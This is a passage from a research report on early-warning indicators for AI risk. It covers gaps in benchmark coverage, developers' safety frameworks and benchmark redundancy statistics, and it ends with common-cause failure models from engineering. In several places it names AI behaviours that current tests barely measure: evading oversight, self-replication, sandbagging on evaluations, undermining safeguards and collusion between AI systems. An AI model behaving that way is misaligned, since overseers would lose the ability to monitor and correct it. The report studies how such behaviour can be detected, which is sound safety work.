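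The row for a tendency to use capabilities harmfully may be close to empty as well. Nearly all of its questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose difficult academic questions are an odd way to test whether a model tends to do harm. Prandi and colleagues take this as a sign that the exam gives the risk high priority. But Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's questions, the hallucination label to 1,852 and the reliability label to 1,855, which suggests that it attached the same three labels to most of the exam.

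The researchers then used their own judgement to assign the 22 items to the Code's four systemic risks, because the Code doesn't provide a mapping. The last column below separates the questions closest to each risk from the rest.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions closest to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuasion or deception |
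| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on cyberattack |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 on autonomy, self-reasoning or power-seeking |

Almost all of the 88.2% for manipulation comes from questions on hallucination and bias. The mapping assigns 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of them are on misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer all of them correctly and still resist its overseers.

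### How much the zeros prove

The agreement between Gemini and the experts mostly reflects common labels, so it provides little evidence of Gemini's accuracy on rare ones. If Gemini's counts are roughly right, a sample of 597 questions would contain an average of about 0.1 cyberattack questions, so the experts probably labelled none.

Even so, labelling errors alone probably don't explain the zeros. If the benchmarks contained ten questions on self-replication and Gemini had an independent 50% chance of missing each one, it would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tries. It could still miss them all if it consistently misapplied the category, but school exams and stereotype tests are unlikely to contain such questions.

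The choice of benchmarks matters much more. The list of 23 included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The audit covered neither, although OpenAI and Anthropic used both. Tests of AI research ability also existed outside the list. Sarma and colleagues cite RE-Bench, published in November 2024, which compares AI agents with human experts at research engineering. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025.

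Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, run specialised tests, but say that this work is often confidential and that no standard system of public reporting includes it. This is a good argument about compliance, because a regulator needs every developer to report evidence in the same form, but it is weaker for early warning, because an observer can use any published result, whatever its form.

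Counting questions also understates the value of specialised tests. One task that takes an agent a day may reveal more about its research ability than a thousand exam questions, but it counts as only one question.

The zeros mean that someone who followed only these six benchmarks would learn nothing direct about self-replication, evasion of oversight or automated AI research, though other tests may have covered them. Evidence on automated AI research has grown considerably since then, with the OpenAI and METR findings described earlier, but much of it depends on data from the developers.

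There is less to report on self-replication and evasion of oversight. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI's framework tracks autonomous replication, undermining of safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on tests). But outsiders can see the results only if the company publishes them.

### What developers monitor

That assessment scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, and the median overall score was 18%. Nine of the twelve monitor between two and four risk domains. Only Google DeepMind covers all four that the assessors looked for: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research. Cohere excludes autonomy and self-replication because it considers the research on them immature. The research may be immature, but that is a reason for extra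 caution when an indicator shows no warning.

A more widespread gap is in monitoring conditions outside the model, such as attackers' growing skills or the falling cost of getting dangerous behaviour out of it. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this. Suppose that in January a harmful task requires a certain model, an expert and $100,000 of computing. By December, free software has replaced the expert and cut the cost to $1,000. The model hasn't changed, so the January test results still describe it accurately, but many more people can now do the harm. An indicator of cost would show the change. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, partly because it considers its own progress in speeding up machine learning research. Meta scored 25% for recognising that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

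Developers also do little to find risks that nobody has listed. None scored above 10% on a process for discovering new risk domains before deployment. Nine scored 10% or less on discovering them after deployment, and Meta and Cohere scored highest at 50%. Meta earned its score for periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops. A coverage audit also misses unlisted risks, because it examines only the rows that someone thought to write.

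Timing is another problem. Seven developers scored 10% or less on committing to an evaluation schedule. Only Anthropic tied evaluations both to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power. Anthropic's scores are based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

These scores measure documents, and practice may be better or worse. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in an earlier draft of the framework. Grok 4's scores on cyber evaluations exceed the thresholds in the draft, so an outsider who relied on them would have lost an indicator just before it was triggered.

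Six companies that promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when the assessment appeared. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. An auditor should therefore check which developers a portfolio covers, as well as which capabilities. A portfolio based on the documents of three or four American companies could cover every capability and still miss a dangerous model from elsewhere.

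### Warning in real time

Sarma and colleagues conclude in their RAND literature review that the field lacks real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains. This is a judgement, and language models did most of the drafting, though human researchers directed and checked it. It is still plausible, because even good indicators can give late warning if nobody updates them often. If a capability doubles every four months, a yearly reading can be eight times too low before the next one is taken.

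Epoch AI, a research organisation, regularly updates figures on computing power, hardware efficiency, electricity use and training costs. A proposed dashboard would extend this work with standard measures of AI's contribution to AI research, such as the share of RE-Bench-style tasks that agents complete. It would also summarise developers' evaluations against their own danger thresholds and, where possible, record how widely agents are used in critical or safety-relevant processes.

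The most informative data would come from inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest recording how many experiments AI agents run and how long they last, how much of the code the agents write, how often they make errors, and which research problems people delegate to them. But a company that is the only one to publish these figures may help its competitors or draw regulators' attention. The paper therefore suggests that companies agree on standard formats now, even if the data stay private at first, so that they could share the data with regulators and trusted evaluators later.

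Until companies share those data, the dashboard would have gaps where its warnings matter most. Outsiders could follow computing power closely while knowing little about how much research AI already does. Sarma and colleagues also recommend using the indicators to organise regular reassessment, and caution against using them as "trip wires" with automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks without a dramatic change in policy, and people dispute the significance of a threshold even as AI crosses it.

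### Specialised tools and society's defences

Tests of general-purpose models leave out specialised AI tools, such as those that design proteins or predict how viruses mutate. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, earlier work with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 of these tools for potential misuse. The researchers marked 13 red (high concern) and 15 amber (each needs a separate assessment). Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus escape immunity.

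Such an index describes the tools that existed on one date. RAND says that no dedicated global observatory tracks new ones, and in mid-2026 it was still developing its own. That observatory would eventually use automated searches to find new tools and a specialised language model to screen them, and experts would then review those that looked most worrying. It would publish summaries and give detailed assessments to trusted government users. Until it is running, observers can consult the index for known dangerous tools but will have difficulty noticing new ones.

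All the indicators so far concern AI systems or the people who use them. How much damage a given capability does also depends on the society exposed to it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring a country's exposure with three groups of indicators:

- *vulnerability*, the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as reliance on digital services
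- *coping capacity*, the means of responding to a shock, such as stockpiles of medicines
- *adaptive capacity*, longer-term measures such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA

These indicators help an observer judge how serious a warning about growing AI capability is, but they do not provide that warning. The same rise in AI's cyberattack skill is more alarming in a country where organisations are slow to install security updates, and that country may need an earlier warning.

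The framework is still a prototype. Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia and found that the country could improve its medical stockpiles, chemical and biological procurement screening, and government cybersecurity. But they had no baseline for adequate resilience, and many of their sources were rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. Up-to-date data were often hard to find. The trial covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, but left out loss of control because the necessary definitions were underdeveloped.

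In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapt the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which they regard as a neglected part of AI governance. Such companies can increase exposure by spreading agents widely, but they can also help customers notice failures and recover from them. Simons and colleagues tested their indicators on Microsoft's public documents, so a score may reflect how fully a company describes its safeguards as much as how well they work.

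### Where the gaps coincide

Combining these sets would fill some gaps, since the biological index covers tools that benchmarks leave out and the resilience indicators cover conditions that developers rarely monitor. But none of the sets covers loss of control well. The six benchmarks contained 31 questions close to it, the median developer scored 6% on safeguards against it, and the resilience framework left it out. The newer evidence on AI research covers one way of losing control, but it does not measure whether a system would evade its overseers.

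The table below shows coverage as of late 2026. Some entries use evidence from 2025 or early 2026, so newer tests may have narrowed a few of the gaps.

| Area | Coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and investment | Good | Sarma and colleagues rate both as highly robust signals, and Epoch AI updates its figures on computing regularly |
| Software engineering | Good | Chan and colleagues find that benchmarks of AI research skill mostly test it, and METR tracks long software tasks |
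| Factual knowledge | Many questions, but a saturated main test | Prandi and colleagues count over 100,000 questions under hallucination; Sarma and colleagues report the clustering of scores on MMLU |
| Automated AI research | Thin but improving | METR and OpenAI published new evidence in autumn 2026; Sarma and colleagues note that companies hold the most informative data |
| Cyberattack | Thin in public benchmarks | Prandi and colleagues find 31 questions; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists it among the domains developers typically monitor |
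| Biological tools | Thin | RAND has rated 57 tools, but its continuous observatory was still in development in mid-2026 |
| Persuasion and deception | Thin | Prandi and colleagues find 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total |
| Social bias | Dependent on one benchmark | Prandi and colleagues trace 96.4% of the questions to BBQ |
| Incidents | Thin | Prandi and colleagues say that industry practice on incident reporting lags; Gandhi and colleagues call for better monitoring |
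| Society's resilience | Prototype only | Gandhi and colleagues tried their indicators on one country, without a baseline |
| Companies that deploy agents | Prototype only | Simons and colleagues tried theirs on one company's public documents |
| Self-replication and evasion of oversight | None in the six benchmarks | Prandi and colleagues find no questions; *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that OpenAI tracks related categories |
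| Collusion between AI systems | None in the six benchmarks | Prandi and colleagues find no questions |
| Attackers' skills and costs | Almost none in developers' frameworks | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives ten of twelve developers 10% or less |
| Risks that nobody has listed | Almost none | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives no developer more than 10% for finding them before deployment |
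| Real-time warning of rapid gains | None as of early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues identify this as a gap and propose a dashboard |

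## Measuring how much indicators repeat one another

Two indicators can use separate data and still give nearly the same reading. To find out how often this happens, researchers build a table of scores with AI models as rows and benchmarks as columns. If two benchmarks rank the models in almost the same order, the second adds little information to the first. The same method would work for other indicators, with months as rows, but the published measurements mostly concern benchmarks.

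### Correlation, components and effective dimensionality

*Rank correlation* measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models. Spearman's version equals 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another. Four models differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ranks suit benchmarks because scores bunch up near a ceiling, which distorts the distances between models but mostly leaves their order alone.

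*Principal component analysis* analyzes all the benchmarks together. The analyst usually rescales each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none dominates just because its scores are more spread out. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The variance a component captures is its *eigenvalue*, λ. With *k* rescaled benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to *k*, so a component's share of the total variance is λ/*k*.

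*Effective dimensionality* turns the eigenvalues into one number, an estimate of how many independent signals the scores carry:

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If one component captures all the variance, the result is 1. If *k* components capture equal shares, it is *k*.

If every pair among six benchmarks correlates at 0.8, the first principal component is their plain average, with an eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5. The other five components each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The effective dimensionality is 6² / (5² + 5 × 0.2²) = 36/25.2, or about 1.4, so by this measure the six scores are equivalent to about 1.4 uncorrelated ones.

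When every pair has the same correlation, the formula simplifies to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ²), which makes it easy to see what further benchmarks of the same sort would add:

| Correlation between every pair | 6 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks | Limit as benchmarks are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

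At a correlation of 0.8, going from six benchmarks to twenty gains almost nothing.

A set with low effective dimensionality can still contain a benchmark that provides information none of the others do. For example, adding one completely unrelated benchmark to the twenty that correlate at 0.8 raises the effective dimensionality only from 1.5 to 1.7. The increase is small because the formula is based on variance, and the twenty similar benchmarks supply nearly all of it. An observer should therefore also check each benchmark's correlation with the others before dropping any.

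The table of scores also doesn't show why two benchmarks agree. If they measure the same ability with independent errors, and each correlates at 0.89 with that ability, they will correlate at about 0.8 with each other. Two benchmarks that share many questions could also correlate at 0.8, because they share errors. The second benchmark is a real check on the first when their errors are independent, but it mostly repeats the same mistakes when they share errors. Telling the cases apart requires looking into why indicators err together, which correlations alone don't show.

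### How much benchmarks overlap

Epoch AI computed rank correlations between benchmarks in its public collection, keeping only those where every pair had at least five models in common. This left 15 benchmarks according to the method description and 17 according to the summary. The median correlation was 0.73. If every pair among 15 benchmarks had exactly that correlation, the effective dimensionality would be about 1.8.

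Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. The gap is small, so choosing one benchmark from each subject adds less variety than it appears to.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component captured about half of the variance. All the weights reported for it were positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an average of all the benchmarks. Compared with components from random data of the same shape, the second component was borderline significant and the others looked like noise.

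That second component gave positive weight to tests of agents that use computers and do office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI suggests the pattern reflects Anthropic's deliberate focus on agentic coding.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured the effective dimensionality of 22 benchmarks and suites. Its main case is Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science questions), MMLU-Pro (exam-style knowledge), and BBH and MuSR (both reasoning). The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7, and between 1.5 and 2.2 in seven subgroups of models. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96. Removing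 MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any of the six.

The leaderboard ranked models by the average of their six scores, and the top of the ranking was unstable. When Sha and Zhao applied 10,000 random sets of weights to the scores, the leader changed in 38% of them, and 23 different models reached first place. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics. Dropping just MMLU-Pro moved that model to fourth and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 places.

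Sha and Zhao attribute this partly to redundancy, since including both BBH and MMLU-Pro counts one signal twice. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because six identical benchmarks would produce the same winner under any weights. The winner changes because some of the scores disagree (IFEval and MuSR correlate at only 0.32), and probably because the top models have similar scores. Redundancy is harmful because it gives extra weight to whatever the similar benchmarks measure, without anyone having decided to do so.

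They also prove how well an average can represent two benchmarks. If two rescaled scores have correlation ρ, their equal-weight average correlates with each of them at

√((1 + ρ)/2),

and no other positive weights do better for whichever benchmark the average represents worse. At ρ = 0.96 the result is 0.99, so averaging loses almost nothing. At ρ = 0 it is 0.71, and at ρ = −0.64 it falls to 0.42. An average is therefore safest exactly where the second benchmark was least needed.

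#### Labels are a poor guide to overlap

Categories within a test can overlap heavily, though test designers often list them as a sign of variety. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can operate software tools, has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that they fell into seven groups. Simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript, for example, correlated at up to 0.84. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, including biology and economics, and the average correlation between them was 0.95.

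BigCodeBench has only one label for its 1,140 practical programming tasks, yet its effective dimensionality was 29, among the highest in the collection. A sample of 100 tasks that all used one programming library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries. Choosing tasks that the same models tended to pass and fail lowered it to about 10. This is another reason not to stratify a sample by subject heading.

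The figure of 29 is far too high as a count of separate skills. When Sha and Zhao shuffled the data to see what chance would produce, only eight of BigCodeBench's components exceeded that level. When they split the models into two random halves, the first component reappeared clearly and the next only marginally. In simulated pass-or-fail data with a known number of abilities, effective dimensionality overstated that number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. It still ranked the simulated tests correctly, so Sha and Zhao recommend it for comparing benchmarks but not for counting abilities.

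The BenchScope results need independent checks. The paper is a preprint, several of its references have placeholder identifiers, and it gives the first component's share of variance on one coding benchmark as 34% in one place and 51% in another. Its best-supported finding is the overlap between BBH and MMLU-Pro, which held in all seven subgroups.

### Predicting the scores that nobody measured

If benchmarks overlap this much, a few scores should be enough to predict the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tested this on public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, collected up to May 2026. Only 2,604 of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or 23%, had a score.

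Their method, BenchPress, first stretches percentage scores with the transformation log(*s*/(100 − *s*)), so that a rise from 95% to 98% counts about as much as one from 50% to 72%. After rescaling each benchmark, it describes every score as a sum:

score ≈ overall average + model's level + benchmark's level + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.

The two *u* values belong to the model and the two *v* values to the benchmark. The program finds the values that best fit the known scores and uses them to fill in the missing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because two gave the smallest errors when they used a related gap-filling method to predict scores they had hidden. In the completed table, the main factor tracks general capability, and all 133 benchmarks have the same sign on it. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from agentic search and competition mathematics, and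 older Claude models score high on it.

When half of each model's scores were hidden, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. Guessing a benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median prediction error was 4.4 points.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's best-known result is that five benchmarks predict the rest of a model's public scores to within 3.9 points. The five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). They picked the five by searching the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. This understates the error, and they acknowledge that the figure doesn't estimate how well the five would predict the scores of future models.

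A stricter test used 27 models released between early 2025 and GPT-5.1. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only data from older models and a few of the new model's own scores, chosen at random. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The 2.6 figure is again too low, because known scores counted as perfect predictions. For example, xAI's Grok 3 Beta had 21 scores in the table, so with ten of them known, nearly half of its errors were zero, and the reported median of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of its real errors. Based on the whole paper, four to five points is a fair estimate of the typical error.

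The typical error is a poor guide to the large errors, which matter more for warning. The intervals that contain the true score 90% of the time were about 27 points wide. If BenchPress predicts that a model will score 40% on a test of cyberattack skill and the alarm level is 50%, the true score could easily be anywhere from 27% to 53%, so the prediction can't rule out an alarm. BenchPress put 92% of pairs of models in the right order when their true scores differed by at least five points, but it identified only 72% of the models in a benchmark's true top tenth.

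#### Where the predictions break

Errors were about forty times larger for the hardest models to predict than for the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the data to see what affected accuracy. Predictions got worse when a benchmark had few recorded scores or no other benchmark closely correlated with it, and when a model had few scores or no similar model in the table. Benchmarks with widely spread scores were also harder to predict. Predictions for the newest third of models got worse when the training data included only the oldest third and left out the middle third.

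All these conditions are common when a new benchmark or model appears. A new benchmark has few scores, and an unusual model has no close relative. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list as a limitation that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for such a model.

By contrast, removing all the benchmarks on the same subject had no detectable effect on the error, which is consistent with the small gap between Epoch AI's categories. The benchmark that was hardest to predict from any other single benchmark was a safety suite. Its closest match was a coding test, with a correlation of 0.62. This is only one suite, but it suggests that observers can't rely on capability scores as a substitute for safety tests.

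### What makes correlations misleading

The biggest distortion comes from comparing models that are years apart. In this invented example, two models come out each year:

| Model | Year | Coding score | Web-search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 3 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 3 | 90 | 80 |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between coding and web search is 0.83, but within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at web search. The correlation is high only because both abilities improved over time, so it wouldn't help anyone judge which of this year's models is better at web search.

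Epoch AI warns that the spread of model release dates affects its own results. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can differ more from others. One partial remedy is to compute correlations only among models released within the same year. Another is to correlate gains between successive models instead of their scores, because a warning system depends on whether a jump on one test tends to accompany a jump on the other.

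Correlations also reverse in real data. In Sha and Zhao's full set of 4,576 models, mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MuSR) correlate at about +0.5. In a subset of 188 models with more detailed public scores, they correlate at −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mostly to the different mix of model sizes. That explanation is doubtful, because the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset and +0.32 in the full set after they adjusted for size. The subset over-represents well-known models, so how models came to be included, or how developers trained them, may explain more of the reversal.

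The overlap between indicators can also vary with the strength of the models. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and computed effective dimensionality in groups of 500 neighbouring models. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 at the top. They suspect that the developers of leading models train them in different ways. If so, a correlation over the whole leaderboard overstates the overlap among the models that an early warning system watches.

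Saturation can look like growing redundancy. As coding agents went from solving 25% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to solving 66%, the benchmark's effective dimensionality fell by 28%. When Sha and Zhao looked only at the 70 of its 500 tasks where the variation between agents had stayed about the same, the decline disappeared. Some tasks had become so easy that they no longer separated the agents, but the agents' abilities had not necessarily become more alike.

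A correlation between two benchmarks is uncertain when few models have been scored on both. With five shared models, the minimum that Epoch AI required, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.98. With 30 models, the interval narrows to about 0.5 to 0.86. Searching many benchmarks for the closest match adds to the problem, because some will match by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 127 of 132 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with another benchmark. But with only five models, two unrelated benchmarks will have a correlation stronger than 0.88, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, so a search through 100 unrelated candidates would find about five. One pair in their table, a test of economically valuable work and a test of web searching, correlates at 0.99 on five models. They caution that all five are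 frontier models, and that whichever is strongest overall tends to lead on both tests.

Missing scores also add bias, because they are not missing at random. Developers choose which results to publish, and popular models get tested on popular benchmarks. If a developer leaves out a test on which its model did surprisingly badly, the table loses a case where the benchmarks disagree, so they look more alike than they are. Filling the gaps can have the same effect. For its principal component analysis, Epoch AI filled each missing score from the five nearest neighbours, which assumes that models with similar known scores also have similar unknown ones.

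Zeng and Papailiopoulos examined blocks of the table with no missing scores and found that two components explained over 90% of the variance in each. But these blocks contain very little data. The one with 13 benchmarks had only six models, which can't produce more than five components, and the one with the most models, 42, covered only four benchmarks.

### Whether to keep a benchmark that others predict

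All the correlations in these studies were measured on existing models. An early warning system has to detect a new model that breaks the pattern, and two indicators that have always given similar results may give different ones for that model.

How likely this is depends on why benchmarks agree. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one they agree only as long as developers keep spreading their effort. In that world, a developer that concentrated on one dangerous skill could raise it while the other scores stayed on trend.

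Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thinks heavy spending on specialised training data may be a stronger sign. Sha and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues in which training models on long chains of reasoning improved their formal reasoning but made them worse at following instructions.

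A long record of agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a coding test has predicted cyberattack test scores well for all 84 models so far. The chance that it fails to do so for the next model could still be as high as 3.5%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If 20 new models come out in a year and each independently has that chance, the probability of at least one failure is about 50%. An observer who had dropped the cyberattack test would see an ordinary coding score for that model and wrongly predict an ordinary cyberattack score.

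Sha and Zhao's advice on pruning is too strong for early warning. They say that when two benchmarks correlate above 0.9, one "can be retired without information loss". That may be reasonable for a leaderboard meant to rank current models, but they acknowledge that highly correlated items may test distinct abilities that current models happen to have in similar amounts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos are more careful, saying that their results identify scores that people can currently infer, not benchmarks that are unnecessary. Running a benchmark whose score is predictable can still show where a model fails, whether it may have seen the questions during training, and how it handles new kinds of data.

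A portfolio doesn't need every benchmark, because scores on some pairs are unlikely to diverge. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos' table, two hallucination tests, LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, correlate at 0.997. They differ mainly in whether the questions concern concepts or objects, and it is hard to think of a training method that would improve one score but not the other. Scores on a coding test and a cyberattack test could diverge more easily, because a developer could train a model specially for attacks, or filter attack material out of its training data, without changing its ordinary coding ability much.

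The observer should therefore start with the correlation, then ask what could make the two scores diverge. If something plausibly could, and the divergence would matter for the target event, the benchmark is worth keeping even at a correlation of 0.95. Depending on the budget, it may not need to run on every model, but it should run on any model whose training differs clearly from that of its predecessors, because the old correlation is least reliable for those models.

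## When many indicators fail for the same reason

Five benchmark scores can all rise because AI systems have become more capable, or because the questions leaked into training data. They can also all stay flat because evaluators ran every test with the same clumsy software. Leaked questions and clumsy software are *shared causes of failure*, single faults that make several indicators wrong at once, so the indicators can agree even when they are wrong.

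To tell a real change from a shared fault, an evaluator can change the suspected fault while keeping the AI system the same. For example, the evaluator can replace the public questions with fresh ones of the same difficulty. If the five scores drop, leaked questions had produced part of the agreement, and if the scores hold, leaks don't explain it. Collecting scores over a longer period doesn't help, because a fault present from the start affects all of them.

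### The beta-factor model

Engineers met this problem in machines with backup parts. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry has led the study of such failures, and that its first guideline on modelling them appeared in a 1975 reactor safety study.

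The simplest model is the *beta-factor model*. Beta (β) is the share of each part's failures that come from a shared cause. The main assumption, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* gives it in a help page for reliability software, is that every part in the group fails when the shared cause occurs. The basic version neglects coincidences between independent failures. With those put back, the probability that all *n* indicators miss the target event is roughly

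βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ,

where *q* is how often each indicator misses it.

Suppose three indicators each miss the event 20% of the time. If they miss independently, all three miss together 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If instead 30% of each indicator's misses have a shared cause, that cause makes all three miss 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. Each indicator also misses independently 14% of the time, and those misses coincide 0.14³ ≈ 0.3% of the time. All three therefore miss together about 6.3% of the time, nearly eight times as often as if all their misses were independent.

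| Indicators of the same kind | All miss, β = 0 | All miss, β = 10% | All miss, β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

Adding more indicators of the same kind never brings the last column below 6%. Adding one that the shared cause can't affect helps much more. If a fourth indicator also misses 20% of the time, but independently of the other three, all four miss together only 1.3% of the time.

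The shared cause also makes silence less reassuring. In the first section's example, the target event had a prior probability of 10% and each indicator had a false alarm rate of 10%. Silence from three independent indicators lowers the probability to about 0.1%, but with β at 30% it falls only to just under 1%. Silence from ten such indicators leaves it higher, at about 2%. Ten working indicators would produce at least one false alarm 65% of the time, so complete silence is some evidence that something is wrong with all of them.

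### Programs that failed together

Indicators built by separate teams may still fail for the same reason. Software engineers once tested whether separate work leads to independent failures. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer counts. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

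Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more inputs.

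Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

The students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. They gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults either, since all those found in the first analysis involved programs from both.

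The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that the exercise was too small to show what a disciplined N-version project could do. In their own experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

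Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also pointed out that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because a vote goes wrong when several programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. They said the UCLA papers gave no sign that anyone had tested for independence. A NASA-led group did test for it, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected independence. Its paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that backup hardware works because parts wear out independently, but that redundant programs won't necessarily fail independently.

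The reply is convincing about independence. The complaint about scale has some force, but it applies to all these experiments, which used small programs, mostly written by students. Redundancy is still useful even when failures are not independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000 inputs, while a group of three voting together failed about 0.4 times. Independent failures would have brought the group's rate down to about one in a million.

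The results also show a limit of the beta-factor model, which assumes that a shared cause makes the whole group fail. Of the 1,255 joint failures, 551 involved just two programs, and none involved more than eight of the 27. Shared faults in AI measurement probably also affect only some indicators, so it matters which ones.

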